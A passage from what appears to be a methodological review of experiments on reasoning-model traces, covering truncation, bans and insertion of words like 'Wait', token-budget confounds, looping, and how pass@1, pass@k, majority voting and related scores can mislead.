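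The design also changes two things at once by adding an error to each trace and removing its ending. An error near the end can do great damage simply because it gives the model a wrong result just before it answers. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a low NLDD may mean either that the model relies little on the step or that the earlier steps were already enough. To test whether the last 15% to 30% of a chain is safe to delete, an experimenter would have to delete it without adding an error. The chains were also short and laid out in explicit steps, unlike the long traces in which reasoning models write "Wait".

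### Removing the whole trace

The most severe cut removes all of the reasoning. *Vestigial reasoning in RL*, a post arguing that useless text can survive training, tried this on a model that had learned to judge loan applications with a written trace. When the model had to give its verdicts directly, they were mostly the same, so it apparently needed little of what it wrote. There was still a small loss, which the post tentatively attributes to an off-distribution effect, since the model had learned to give verdicts after a trace and an empty one was unfamiliar.

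The experiment can't confirm this guess, though it is plausible, because the loss could equally come from a minority of difficult applications for which the reasoning did help. Agreement between verdicts can also be misleading when there are few possible verdicts. If a model approves 80% of applications with its trace and 80% without it, the two sets of verdicts would agree 68% of the time by chance.

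Further training could test the guess. If the loss disappears after the model practises answering without a trace, unfamiliarity is a good explanation. If the loss remains, the trace was probably helping the model answer. In a related experiment, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues trained one copy of the model to reason before answering their puzzles and another to answer directly. On puzzles where the reasoning model's traces ended with low CIR and were too vague for another model to follow, the model that answered directly scored 5.3 points higher on average. On the other puzzles, the reasoning model scored 18 points higher.

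This suggests that a low score can identify tasks that don't need a written trace, at least when a second measure agrees with it. The comparison is less informative about what the reasoning model does, because the model trained to answer directly may have learned a different method. The reasoning model could still depend on its trace for a task that another model can do without one.

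## Unequal token budgets

Truncation shortens the reasoning on purpose, while a word ban usually shortens it as a side effect, because a model that can't write "Wait" starts fewer re-checks. Inserting the word lengthens the reasoning, since the model continues when it would have stopped. Either way, the model with the word usually generates more tokens than the model without it. Extra tokens give the model more computation and more written working to build on, so they might raise accuracy whatever words they contain. They can also lower accuracy if the model reaches its token limit before it answers. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of the word and the extra tokens.

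Giving both conditions the same token limit doesn't equalize how many tokens they use. Suppose a model averages 3,000 tokens normally and 2,200 when certain tokens are banned. A limit of 32,000 will hardly affect either condition, but the unrestricted model will still do more computation. A limit of 2,500 will cut off the unrestricted model far more often than the restricted one.

### Finished and unfinished responses

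Let $F$ be the share of responses that finish within the limit, $a_f$ the accuracy of those responses and $a_u$ the accuracy of the rest. Overall accuracy is

$$A=F\,a_f+(1-F)\,a_u$$

*The Coupling Tax* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to calculate how much a token limit reduces a reasoning model's accuracy. The value of $a_u$ depends partly on how the experimenter handles unfinished responses. It is zero if they count as wrong, but it can be well above zero if a program searches the unfinished text for a number or makes the model guess.

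A harmful ban can appear to help when responses have a token limit. In an invented benchmark of 50 easy and 50 hard questions, a model with unlimited tokens gets 90% of the easy questions right with or without the ban, but the ban lowers its accuracy on the hard ones from 40% to 30%. Under a limit of 4,000 tokens, with unfinished responses counted as wrong, all the easy responses still finish, while 20% of the hard ones finish without the ban and 60% with it. If right and wrong answers to the hard questions are equally likely to finish, with or without the ban, overall accuracy is 49% without the ban and 54% with it.

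| | Without the ban | With the ban | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses that finish | 60% | 80% | +20 points |
| Accuracy under the limit | 49% | 54% | +5 points |
| Accuracy of finished responses | 81.7% | 67.5% | −14.2 points |
| Accuracy with unlimited tokens | 65% | 60% | −5 points |

Under the limit, the ban gains 8 points because more responses finish and loses 3 because the reasoning is worse. Looking only at finished responses makes the ban seem almost three times as harmful as it is, because the ban lets more hard questions into that group.

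### A limit of 4,096 tokens

Yu and colleagues, whose word bans often left checking in place, stopped every response at 4,096 tokens. The 7-billion-parameter model they tested scored 21.6% on AIME 2024 without the ban and 23.4% with it. The same model can score much higher with a larger token limit. Its developer, DeepSeek, allows up to 32,768 tokens in its evaluations, and PromptLayer's page on the model, *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B*, lists an AIME 2024 score of 55.5%. Hugging Face re-tested the model and reported 51.3% in *OpenR1-Distill-7B*. Yu and colleagues, DeepSeek, and Hugging Face all sampled at a temperature of 0.6.

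The token limit could produce the ban's 1.8-point advantage if the finish rate rose by only 3.6 points and half of the additional finished responses were correct.

Wang and colleagues tested their own ban, NoWait, on the same model with a limit of 32,768 tokens, and accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 34.67% to 26.67%. Without the ban, their traces averaged 7,755 tokens, nearly twice the length that Yu and colleagues allowed. Together, the two results fit the invented example well, since a ban looks slightly helpful under the tight limit and clearly harmful under the loose one. But the two teams banned different words, and other factors also affect these scores. Wang and colleagues' baseline is about 20 points below DeepSeek's at the same limit, perhaps because they ran the model without its usual chat template. A tight limit also doesn't always favour a ban. Yu and colleagues' ban lowered the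 accuracy of their smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter model from 15.1% to 10.1% on the same problems.

The limit also complicates one of Yu and colleagues' controls. In one condition they banned random words such as "near" and "left", and in another they banned words as frequent as the reflection markers. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 20.1% and 20.5% on AIME 2024 under these bans, compared with 23.4% under the ban on markers. Yu and colleagues infer that the effect is specific to reflection markers. That may be so, but banning "near" probably saves few tokens, so fewer responses may have finished within the limit. A better control would ban words whose removal shortens the traces as much as removing the markers does.

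Wang and colleagues gave NoWait and the unrestricted models the same token limit, and counted responses that reached it as wrong. In a third condition, NoThinking, which tries to make the model skip its reasoning, the model had to give a final answer after 10,000 tokens. On AIME 2024, QwQ-32B scored 46.67% with NoThinking and 71.33% with NoWait, and Wang and colleagues conclude that such models cannot skip thinking. But the NoWait responses averaged 11,907 tokens, more than NoThinking allowed, so the lower limit may explain part of the gap. It probably explains little of the result for Qwen3-32B, which averaged 2,511 tokens with NoThinking and scored 25.33%.

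### Direct answers under tight limits

A tight token limit can severely reduce a model's performance. Nie and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 GSM8K test questions in thinking mode, where the model writes a trace before its answer, and in non-thinking mode, where it writes only a short solution.

| Limit | Mode | Average tokens | Finished | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | Non-thinking | 146 | 88.8% | 87.5% |
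| 256 | Thinking | 255 | 1.4% | 18.0% |
| 512 | Non-thinking | 152 | 99.7% | 93.1% |
| 512 | Thinking | 460 | 37.4% | 56.9% |

A 256-token limit cut off 98.6% of the thinking responses. The 1.4% that finished were all correct, so the unfinished ones must have contributed 16.6 points of the 18.0% overall accuracy. Unfinished responses could be marked correct because the scoring program searched them for an answer and took the last number if it found nothing better. At 512 tokens, 37.4% of responses finished. Finished responses were right 99.0% of the time and unfinished ones 31.8%, for an overall accuracy of 0.374 × 99.0 + 0.626 × 31.8 = 56.9%.

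Thinking mode caught up at a limit of 2,048 tokens. The 99.0% figure does not show how accurate all responses would be with enough tokens, because the responses that finish early probably answer the easier questions.

A tight token limit can even make reasoning seem to get worse with model size when only the thinking scores are compared. At 512 tokens, a 27-billion-parameter model scored 95.5% without thinking and 18.4% with thinking, because its traces were longer and only 0.7% of them finished.

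Nie and colleagues address this by giving reasoning and answering separate token limits. The model reasons up to the first limit, then a second pass in non-thinking mode reads the trace, finished or not, and writes the answer. On MATH-500, with up to 4,096 tokens for reasoning, this scored 74.0%, compared with 71.0% when the trace and the answer shared those tokens. The 3-point gain does not isolate the effect of sharing, because the method also tries each question without thinking first, and the second pass can do some of the calculation that the trace left out.

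*Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (Ma, He and colleagues, 2025) introduced NoThinking, which Wang and colleagues later borrowed, and tried to match the number of tokens that each method used. NoThinking fills the model's reasoning section with the sentence "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." and then lets the model write its solution. Without a matched budget, it used between a half and a fifth as many tokens as normal thinking. It did about as well as normal thinking on two sets of formal proofs, but was less accurate on other tasks when given a single attempt.

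To match the budgets, they set a limit for both methods. When a response reached it, they closed the reasoning section if it was still open and appended "Final Answer:". On AMC 2023, at about 700 tokens, NoThinking scored 51.3% and normal thinking 28.9%. At around 3,500 tokens, normal thinking was ahead on single attempts. (NoThinking did better when the model had several attempts.)

These forced endings bring back the problems of truncation. After 700 tokens, a NoThinking response may be a nearly complete solution, while a thinking response is still near the start of a long search. The NoThinking response therefore probably contains more usable results when the model is forced to answer. The model also isn't given the limit in advance, so it can't plan a shorter search. The comparison is useful for choosing a mode under a 700-token limit, but it is much weaker evidence of what thinking contributes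 when it has room to finish.

### Adding "Wait"

Inserting a word gives the model extra computation, so any improvement may not come from the word itself. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces. When the model was about to end its reasoning, they blocked the end marker and appended "Wait". Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 50.0% to 56.7%, or two more problems out of 30. The gains levelled off after six insertions, and blocking the end marker too often could send the model into a loop.

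They also compared "Wait" with other ways of making the model continue. In each case they blocked the ending twice.

| Text added | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending not blocked | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| Nothing | 50.0% | 90.2% | 55.1% |
| "Alternatively" | 50.0% | 92.2% | 59.6% |
| "Hmm" | 50.0% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| "Wait" | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

The row with no added word is a useful control because the model also had to keep reasoning in that condition. Accuracy didn't improve on any of the three benchmarks and fell on two, so more computation was not enough by itself to raise accuracy. Adding a word seems to have helped the model use the extra computation, but the choice of word made little difference. The model solved one more AIME problem with "Wait" than with "Hmm" and scored the same with both on the other two benchmarks.

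A difference of one problem is very little evidence. In *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025), repeated runs of a distilled 32-billion-parameter model on the same 30 problems scored from 60.0% to 83.3%, a range of seven problems. The s1 experiments always chose the most likely token, which removes this sampling noise, but a slightly different prompt could still change one answer. The added words may also have led to different amounts of further reasoning, so even these rows don't control for token use.

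A graph in which accuracy rises with the number of thinking tokens can mislead readers about the effect of insertion. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, attributes most of the rise in s1's graph to limits that cut the reasoning below its normal length. Wu got similar curves by imposing lower and lower limits on three other models, two of which had not been trained on long traces. Such a curve shows that cutting reasoning short lowers accuracy, but not that extending it beyond its normal length helps.

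When Wu examined repeated insertions, s1's accuracy rose at the fourth "Wait" and fell at the fifth because its answer to the same problem kept changing. In separate tests of four other models, between 70% and 98.9% of answers stayed the same after each insertion. After the second "Wait", DeepSeek-V3 repeated its previous response word for word 86.7% of the time. These repeated responses added tokens but no new reasoning, so a token count can overstate how much useful computation an insertion adds.

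Longer reasoning can also reduce accuracy. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, tested three distilled DeepSeek models on GSM8K, MATH-500 and AIME 2024. In one set of runs, accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as the average thinking length grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980 tokens. The other models and benchmarks showed the same rise and fall. They capped the reasoning to get lengths below the model's normal one, and repeatedly added "Wait" to get lengths above it. Part of the rise may therefore come from truncating the reasoning less, as in Wu's analysis, but the cap can't explain the fall.

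They suggest that extra thinking spreads the model's answers more widely. In their simplified version, the answer is a number drawn from a normal distribution, and the reward is a bell curve around the best answer. If $d$ is the distance between the two centres and $V$ the sum of the two variances, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[r]=\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi V}}\exp\!\left(-\frac{d^2}{2V}\right)$$

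This is largest when $V=d^2$. If a model's typical answer is wrong, a little more spread can therefore help by putting some answers closer to the best one, but too much spread leaves fewer answers near it. In the smallest model, the entropy of the answers rose as the researchers added more thinking, which fits their account but doesn't establish the cause. The model would also rarely write a trace with so many "Wait"s on its own, and reasoning from such unusual text could make its answers both more varied and worse.

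### Loops

Sometimes a larger token budget doesn't help because the model is repeating itself. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave reasoning models up to 30,000 tokens for each AIME problem and counted a response as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times. When the models always chose the most likely token, the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model looped in 76% of its responses and the 32-billion-parameter one in 37%. Looping became less common as the temperature rose.

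Loops also tend to occur on hard problems. OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small distilled model, had a looping rate of 51% on hard AIME problems and 13% on easy ones. A looping response uses up its whole budget, so a ban could help most on hard problems, by breaking the loop.

Pipis and colleagues start their explanation with a student model that imitates a teacher. At some step, the teacher either makes progress, with probability $1-p$, or revisits earlier work, with probability $p$. Revisiting earlier work is easy to imitate, but the correct next step depends on the problem. The student can't identify which of $n$ possible steps is correct, so the best it can do is give each a probability of $(1-p)/n$.

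With $p=0.3$ and $n=5$, the teacher makes progress 70% of the time, but the student assigns a probability of only 14% to each forward step and 30% to going back. If the student always chooses its most likely option, it goes back every time and never gets out.

Now suppose that going back always begins with "Wait", and an experimenter bans the word. The probability of each forward step rises to 20%, so the student has to try one and picks the right one a fifth of the time. The ban raises accuracy, but this doesn't mean that re-checking is generally harmful. A higher temperature could also have led the student to try a forward step.

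This is a prediction from the model of looping, since the study varied the temperature and not the available words. Banning reflection markers won't break every loop. On one problem, OpenThinker3-1.5B kept repeating that "the word is the pair sorted", which contains no reflection marker.

When a model is stuck in a loop, forcing its reasoning to end makes it guess, and the guess may be correct. On GPQA Diamond, s1 scored 56.6% without forced endings and 57.6% when Muennighoff and colleagues ended its reasoning after about 30,000 tokens, a difference of two questions. They attribute the slight improvement to responses stuck in loops. Forcing endings in only one condition can therefore create a small difference in accuracy, even when the token limit is very high.

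### Accounting for length

The most informative remedy for unequal budgets is to report accuracy at many limits instead of one. If unfinished responses count as wrong, this takes only one set of runs with a high limit. A model doesn't know its limit, so a lower one would have stopped the same response earlier without changing the text before that point. Accuracy at a limit of $b$ tokens is then

$$A(b)=\Pr(\text{correct and } L\le b)$$

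where $L$ is the length of the response. In the invented benchmark, the curve for the ban would be higher at 4,000 tokens and lower at the end. A reader could see that the apparent benefit depends on the limit. But when curves cross, there is no single effect to report, and the lower part of each curve mostly shows how quickly the model finishes. If the experimenter forces an answer at every limit instead, each point needs further runs and the confounds of truncation return.

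Another option, which takes less compute, is to set a high limit and report the share of responses that finish in each condition. If nearly all of them finish in both, the limit can't explain much of the difference. But high limits take a lot of compute on hard problems, and looping responses won't finish at any limit, so it helps to count loops separately. The two conditions may also still use different numbers of tokens under a high limit.

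Length-matched controls directly equalize the number of tokens used. An experimenter who inserts "Wait" can insert a different phrase in a control run and let the model continue for the same length. Alternatively, the experimenter can use the same number of tokens on separate attempts. Ghosal and colleagues divided a budget of 16,000 tokens among independent traces and took the most common answer, which gave up to 22% higher accuracy than one extended trace. This suggests that extending a single trace is a poor use of tokens, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of "Wait", because voting also contributes to the difference.

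Choosing traces that happen to have the same length is riskier. If two traces each have 2,000 tokens but one used 500 of them for re-checking, the problem in that trace took only 1,500 tokens to solve, so it was probably easier. Muennighoff and colleagues found a related bias when they resampled s1's responses until they fit a length limit. Accuracy was higher at tighter limits. They suspect that short responses come mostly from runs that were on the right track from the start, while long ones contain mistakes and backtracking.

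Even an exact length match can remove the effect the experimenter is looking for, because the word may work by lengthening the reasoning. In the pencil example, the model can't redo the sum after "Wait" without generating more tokens. Length is then a mediator between the word and the correct answer.

Suppose a habit of re-checking adds 200 tokens and raises accuracy by 6 points, while 200 tokens of other reasoning would raise it by 5. At equal length, the habit adds only 1 point, which is the right figure for deciding how to use 200 tokens. The right figure for whether the habit helps the model is 6 points, and the fair way to measure it is to give both conditions the same ample token limit and let them use different amounts of it. A model that lost the habit without replacing it would score 6 points lower, so it would be a mistake to call the habit superstitious because of the 1-point difference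 at equal length.

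## Scoring one attempt or many

Whether a ban or a cut appears to help also depends on how many attempts the model gets at each question. Pass@1 allows one attempt, while pass@k counts a question as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If a model solves question $i$ with probability $p_i$ on each independent attempt, all $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p_i)^k$, so over $N$ questions

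$$\text{pass@}k=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[1-(1-p_i)^k\big]$$

Pass@1 measures reliability, or how often a single attempt succeeds. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as what a user experiences from a single query. Pass@k at large $k$ measures reachability, or whether the model can reach a correct answer at all. A question the model solves once in 20 attempts on average scores 5% at $k=1$ and 96% at $k=64$.

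Experimenters don't know $p_i$, so they sample $n$ attempts at each question, with $n$ at least as large as $k$, and count the correct ones, $c$. If they then drew $k$ of the $n$ attempts at random, the chance of drawing only wrong ones would be the number of ways to choose $k$ wrong attempts divided by the number of ways to choose any $k$. The estimate for one question is therefore

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k}=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

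With 16 attempts, 2 of them correct, the estimate of pass@4 is 1 − 1001/1820, or 45%. This estimator is unbiased: its average over repeated experiments is the true pass@k. Putting 2/16 into the first formula as if it were the true probability gives 41%, and this method underestimates pass@k on average. For $k=1$ the estimator is $c/n$, so it uses every attempt, not just the first.

An intervention can move the two scores in opposite directions. Suppose a benchmark has two questions, and banning "Wait" makes the model's answers to both more varied.

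| | Chance on question 1 | Chance on question 2 | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the ban | 100% | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| With the ban | 70% | 10% | 40% | 91% |

Without the ban, extra attempts don't help, because the model always gets one question right and the other wrong. With the ban, at least one of 16 attempts is almost certain to be right on question 1 and has an 81% chance of being right on question 2. The ban therefore lowers the score by 10 points for someone who asks once, but raises it by 41 points for someone who asks 16 times and can recognise a correct answer.

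### Sixteen attempts under a word ban

Yu and colleagues tested their word ban with up to 16 attempts on all four benchmarks. The table gives pass@1 then pass@16, in per cent. "Instruction" is the prompt to write formally and avoid the markers.

| Model and benchmark | No suppression | Ban | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, BIG-Bench Hard | 28.0 / 64.5 | 28.5 / 64.2 | 33.1 / 81.3 |
| 1.5B, MMLU-Pro | 7.7 / 37.8 | 8.9 / 38.8 | 9.4 / 43.4 |
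| 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 15.1 / 35.3 | 10.1 / 36.3 | 6.7 / 40.0 |
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 78.6 / 95.9 | 75.6 / 95.1 | 78.2 / 96.0 |
| 7B, BIG-Bench Hard | 63.7 / 90.9 | 66.0 / 91.5 | 61.6 / 91.1 |
| 7B, MMLU-Pro | 38.7 / 70.1 | 41.5 / 72.0 | 32.7 / 70.2 |
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 21.6 / 48.1 | 23.4 / 58.8 | 23.3 / 46.7 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 91.2 / 97.3 | 89.5 / 98.3 | 87.7 / 98.0 |

The larger model's results on GSM8K resemble the invented example. With the ban, pass@1 fell from 91.2% to 89.5% while pass@16 rose from 97.3% to 98.3%. Out of 1,319 questions, the model got about 22 fewer right on a typical attempt but solved about 13 more in at least one of 16 attempts. The instruction produced this pattern more often than the ban did. It lowered pass@1 in five of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, and pass@16 rose in all five.

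Yu and colleagues argue that if the markers were necessary for reasoning, suppressing them should make correct answers harder to find as $k$ grows. Since the gains from suppression often grow with $k$, they conclude that the markers change how the reasoning is organised and how the samples are spread, but not the model's underlying ability.

High-k gains do show that the model can reach those answers without the markers. But a marker may be valuable because it makes a single attempt more reliable, and pass@16 can hide that benefit completely. Suppose there are 100 questions. On 98 of them, re-checking raises the chance of a correct answer from 80% to 90%. On the other two, it makes the model settle on the same wrong answer every time, whereas without re-checking the model would be right 20% of the time. Re-checking then raises pass@1 from 78.8% to 88.2% but lowers pass@16 from 99.9% to 98.0%,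 so it would look harmful to anyone who saw only pass@16.

### Guesses and unfinished answers

The most striking gain in the table is on BIG-Bench Hard, where the instruction raised the smaller model's pass@16 from 64.5% to 81.3%, and its score reached nearly 95% at 128 attempts. This gain is poor evidence about markers, because the instruction did not reliably remove them, while the ban removed every listed word and left pass@16 at 64.2%. The gain probably came from some other effect of the instruction, such as the formal style.

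Guessing makes such gains easier to produce. Many BIG-Bench Hard tasks use multiple-choice or yes/no questions. A model that picks at random among four options is right 25% of the time on one attempt, and at least once in 16 attempts 99% of the time. Suppose the model gives a readable answer on only 20% of attempts, perhaps because it runs out of tokens, and each answer is a random guess among four options. Then pass@1 is 5% and pass@16 is 56%. If an instruction raises the share of attempts with an answer to 40%, pass@1 becomes 10% and pass@16 becomes 81%, although every answer is still a guess.

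The smaller model's MMLU-Pro scores suggest that many of its responses contained no answer the scoring program could use. Most of that benchmark's questions have ten options, so random guessing would score about 10% on one attempt and about 81% on 16. The model scored 7.7% and 37.8%, and a model that always gave a valid answer would be unlikely to do worse than chance.

The token limit could account for the ban's small gain in pass@1 on AIME 2024 with the larger model, and it may also explain part of the 10.7-point gain in pass@16. If a hard question normally takes more tokens than the limit allows, perhaps 1% of attempts finish with the right answer. If shorter traces raised that to 10%, pass@16 on the question would rise from 15% to 81%. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so blind guessing contributes little at $k=16$.

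### Scores that cannot both be averages

The instruction's AIME results for the smaller model contain an inconsistency. Yu and colleagues report a pass@1 of 6.7% and a pass@2 of 23.3%. For any question,

$$1-(1-p)^2=2p-p^2\le 2p$$

so pass@2 can be at most twice pass@1. If 6.7% were the true average, pass@2 could not exceed 13.4%.

Their definition of pass@1 probably explains the discrepancy. They count whether the first sampled attempt is correct. All four scores in this row (6.7, 23.3, 30.0 and 40.0) are multiples of 1/30, which suggests a single run, as with Song and colleagues' AIME scores. The first attempt could have solved only two questions by bad luck, and the second another five. Yu and colleagues say they averaged five runs, but that would rarely give multiples of 1/30 in every column. The 15.1% without suppression can't be an average of five first attempts, because 150 answers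 can give 14.7% or 15.3% but nothing between. The two rows therefore seem to come from different calculations.

If the 23.3% is accurate, the true pass@1 is at least 11.7%, so most of the apparent fall from 15.1% to 6.7% is chance. The same model's MMLU-Pro scores under the instruction are also slightly inconsistent. For a given pass@1, pass@2 is highest when every question is equally hard, so a pass@1 of 9.4% implies a pass@2 of at most 17.9%, but the reported figure is 18.4%.

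### Answers without thinking

Skipping the reasoning section altogether can also look better as the number of attempts, $k$, grows. When Ma and colleagues tested their NoThinking method without matching token budgets, any deficit on single attempts shrank as $k$ grew, and NoThinking had caught up with thinking by the largest $k$ on each benchmark. On AMC 2023 and OlympiadBench, however, an ordinary instruction-tuned model without reasoning training also caught up, so the result at high $k$ may reflect those benchmarks more than the effect of thinking.

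When both methods had a budget of about 3,500 tokens per attempt, NoThinking scored higher from two attempts onward. To explain this, Ma and colleagues measured how varied each method's answers were, using entropy. Neither method had consistently higher average entropy, but NoThinking's entropy varied less between questions. On AIME 2025 at 3,500 tokens, its standard deviation was 1.37 for NoThinking and 2.06 for thinking. They suggest that this more even spread helps pass@k, as in the two-question example, but they don't think it explains the whole difference.

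A high pass@k is less useful to someone who can't tell which of the k answers is correct. They could instead use majority voting, which takes the most common answer. With many attempts, this works if the right answer is more likely than any single wrong one. In the two-question example, voting would solve question 1 with or without the ban. It would solve question 2, where the right answer has a 10% chance, only if each wrong answer were less likely than that.

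Ma and colleagues report both scores for the same sets of attempts:

| Benchmark and tokens per attempt | Method | pass@k | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, 3,500 | Thinking | 73.3% | 43.3% |
| AIME 2024, 3,500 | NoThinking | 77.3% | 46.7% |
| AIME 2025, 3,500 | Thinking | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| AIME 2025, 3,500 | NoThinking | 53.7% | 33.3% |
| AMC 2023, 2,400 | Thinking | 92.5% | 77.5% |
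| AMC 2023, 2,400 | NoThinking | 95.0% | 77.5% |

NoThinking's lead of nearly 14 points on AIME 2025 shrinks to one question out of 30 when the answer is chosen by vote. Most of its additional correct answers were too rare to win a vote. When Ma and colleagues instead picked the model's most confident response, NoThinking did worse than thinking on all three benchmarks, although it did better again when they weighted votes by confidence.

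With formal proofs, a program can check each attempt and keep any that is valid, so pass@k is the accuracy a user gets. On two sets of formal proofs, several NoThinking attempts matched the accuracy of a single full thinking response while using a quarter as many tokens in total.

Total tokens matter whenever attempts differ in length. Suppose a ban shortens the average attempt from 3,000 to 2,200 tokens and lowers its chance of solving a hard question from 10% to 8%. With 16 attempts each, the unrestricted model solves the question 81% of the time and the restricted model 74%. But the unrestricted model uses 48,000 tokens for its 16 attempts. With that many tokens, the restricted model could make about 22 attempts and would solve the question 84% of the time, even though each attempt is less likely to succeed.

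On OlympiadBench, parallel NoThinking attempts scored 55.8%, compared with 54.1% for one full thinking response, at a ninth of the latency. This does not show a ninefold saving in tokens, because latency depends on the length of an attempt and does not count the tokens used by other attempts running in parallel.

### Does a high k reveal what a model can do?

Yu and colleagues' argument depends on the idea that many attempts reveal a model's underlying ability, which researchers have disputed mainly in work on reinforcement learning. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared trained models with their base models, using up to 1,024 attempts per question. The trained models did better on single attempts, but the base models overtook them once the number of attempts, $k$, reached the tens or hundreds. Training Qwen2.5-7B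 on competition mathematics raised pass@1 on held-out problems from 10.2% to 28.3% but lowered pass@256 from 69.1% to 63.9%.

They conclude that this training makes the model produce reasoning the base model was already capable of more often, but adds no new reasoning, and that the base model's ability sets the upper limit. If that is right, the same test should work for a habit, and a ban that left pass@256 unchanged would show that the habit adds nothing to what the model can do.

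At such high values of $k$, some correct answers could be lucky guesses. A program that guessed AIME answers blindly would solve under 2% of questions in 16 attempts but 64% in 1,024. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct answers to the hardest questions it had solved. They found at least one answer with sound reasoning for 24 of 25 GSM8K questions, and for 5 of 6 AIME questions after they set aside an ambiguous case. They also found the same crossing in programming tasks, where a guess would almost never pass all the tests. Lucky guesses therefore can't explain the whole result, although six AIME questions is a very small sample.

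Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, checked the reasoning on a larger scale. Their score, CoT-Pass@K, replaces $c$ in the estimator with the number of attempts that have both a correct answer and correct reasoning. By this score, a 32-billion-parameter base model no longer caught up with its trained counterpart on AIME 2024 and 2025, even at 1,024 attempts. The effect was weaker on MATH-500 and AMC 2023, and there was no improvement on Minerva, a benchmark with many physics problems. An 8-billion-parameter model judged each trace's reasoning several times. If this judge rejected sound but untidy reasoning more often than neat reasoning, the base model would be at a disadvantage.

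Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Pass@k*, make reliability explicit instead. Their Cover@τ is the share of questions that a model gets right on at least a fraction τ of its attempts. In the two-question example, the ban lowers Cover@0.7 not at all, lowers Cover@0.8 from 50% to zero, and raises Cover@0.05 from 50% to 100%. Pass@k is a weighted average of these values,

$$\text{pass@}k=\int_0^1 k(1-\tau)^{k-1}\,\text{Cover@}\tau\;d\tau$$

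and as $k$ grows, nearly all the weight moves to values of τ close to zero. On one set of probability problems with only 30 different answers, the untrained model reached 100% after 8,192 attempts. Over five kinds of mathematics problem that differed from the training problems, it got 14.9% of questions right at least a fifth of the time, but only 1.1% at least four fifths of the time. After GRPO training, the figures were 22.7% and 12.0%.

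A model can also learn to solve new questions while the total it can solve falls. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tracked questions that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable during training, but the model lost more questions than it gained. Chance could account for some of the apparent gains, since a question with a 0.1% chance of success per attempt would fail all 256 attempts about 77% of the time. More convincingly, when they trained only on questions with no success in eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks.

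The crossing may be less common than the graphs suggest. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, tested whether a trained model was reliably ahead of its base model at some $k$ and reliably behind at a larger one. Four of the trained models that Yue and colleagues used all appeared to cross, but only one passed the test, narrowly, and it failed after a correction for running several tests. The result could also depend on the token limit. One 1.5-billion-parameter model showed no crossing at 8,000 tokens, an uncertain one at 16,000 and a clear one at 32,000. The 8,000-token limit cut off 30.6% of the base model's responses and 12.2% of the trained model's.

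With 1,060 new problems and a limit of about 32,000 tokens, Yang found clear crossings in two 1.5-billion-parameter models and none in two 7-billion-parameter ones. In the smaller models, the loss came from 2% to 3% of the problems, on which the trained model kept giving the same wrong answer. On average, training improved results on the hard problems. The base model solved each of two AIME problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one 105 times and the other never. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) also places the losses on borderline problems, where training can commit a model to a wrong approach before it has sampled a rare correct one. A re-checking habit could likewise cause losses on a few questions and still help on most.

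Papers still disagree about whether training can extend what a model is able to solve. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that training changes the distribution of outputs but not the internal representations of arithmetic errors. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on suitably chosen problems can take a model beyond its base. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that sharpening existing skills can itself bring new solutions within reach. If a problem takes ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time, it will solve the problem about once in 1,000 attempts, so 16 attempts nearly always fail. If a habit raises the success rate of each step to 90%, about one attempt in three succeeds. The habit has only made each step more reliable, but a researcher using pass@16 would find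 that the model can now solve a problem it couldn't solve before.

### Matching the score to the question

| Question about the habit | Score to compare | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Does it make a typical attempt more likely to be right? | pass@1 over all samples | Give both conditions the same ample token limit |
| Can the model reach the answer without it? | pass@k | Report the chance level and the share of unfinished responses |
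| Does it help someone who takes the most common answer? | Majority vote | Use the same number of attempts |
| Is it a good use of tokens? | Any of these scores at equal total tokens | Count the tokens of every attempt |
| Does it lead to sound reasoning? | CoT-Pass@K | Test the judge on traces from both conditions |

Pass@1 is usually the right score for deciding whether a habit is functional, because most users ask once and can't check the answer. Pass@k matters more where a program can verify each attempt, as with formal proofs. Moderate values of $k$ are easier to interpret. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO* recommends values between 2 and 32, because larger ones reward repeated guessing and blur the differences between models. Even 16 attempts are too many for yes-or-no questions, because random guessing would almost always produce a correct answer at least once.

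Experimenters don't have to choose one score if they publish $n$ and $c$ for every question in each condition. Readers can then calculate pass@1 and pass@k, and see whether a gain at high $k$ comes from many questions or from a few that went from no correct attempts to one.

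## Easy benchmarks and small test sets

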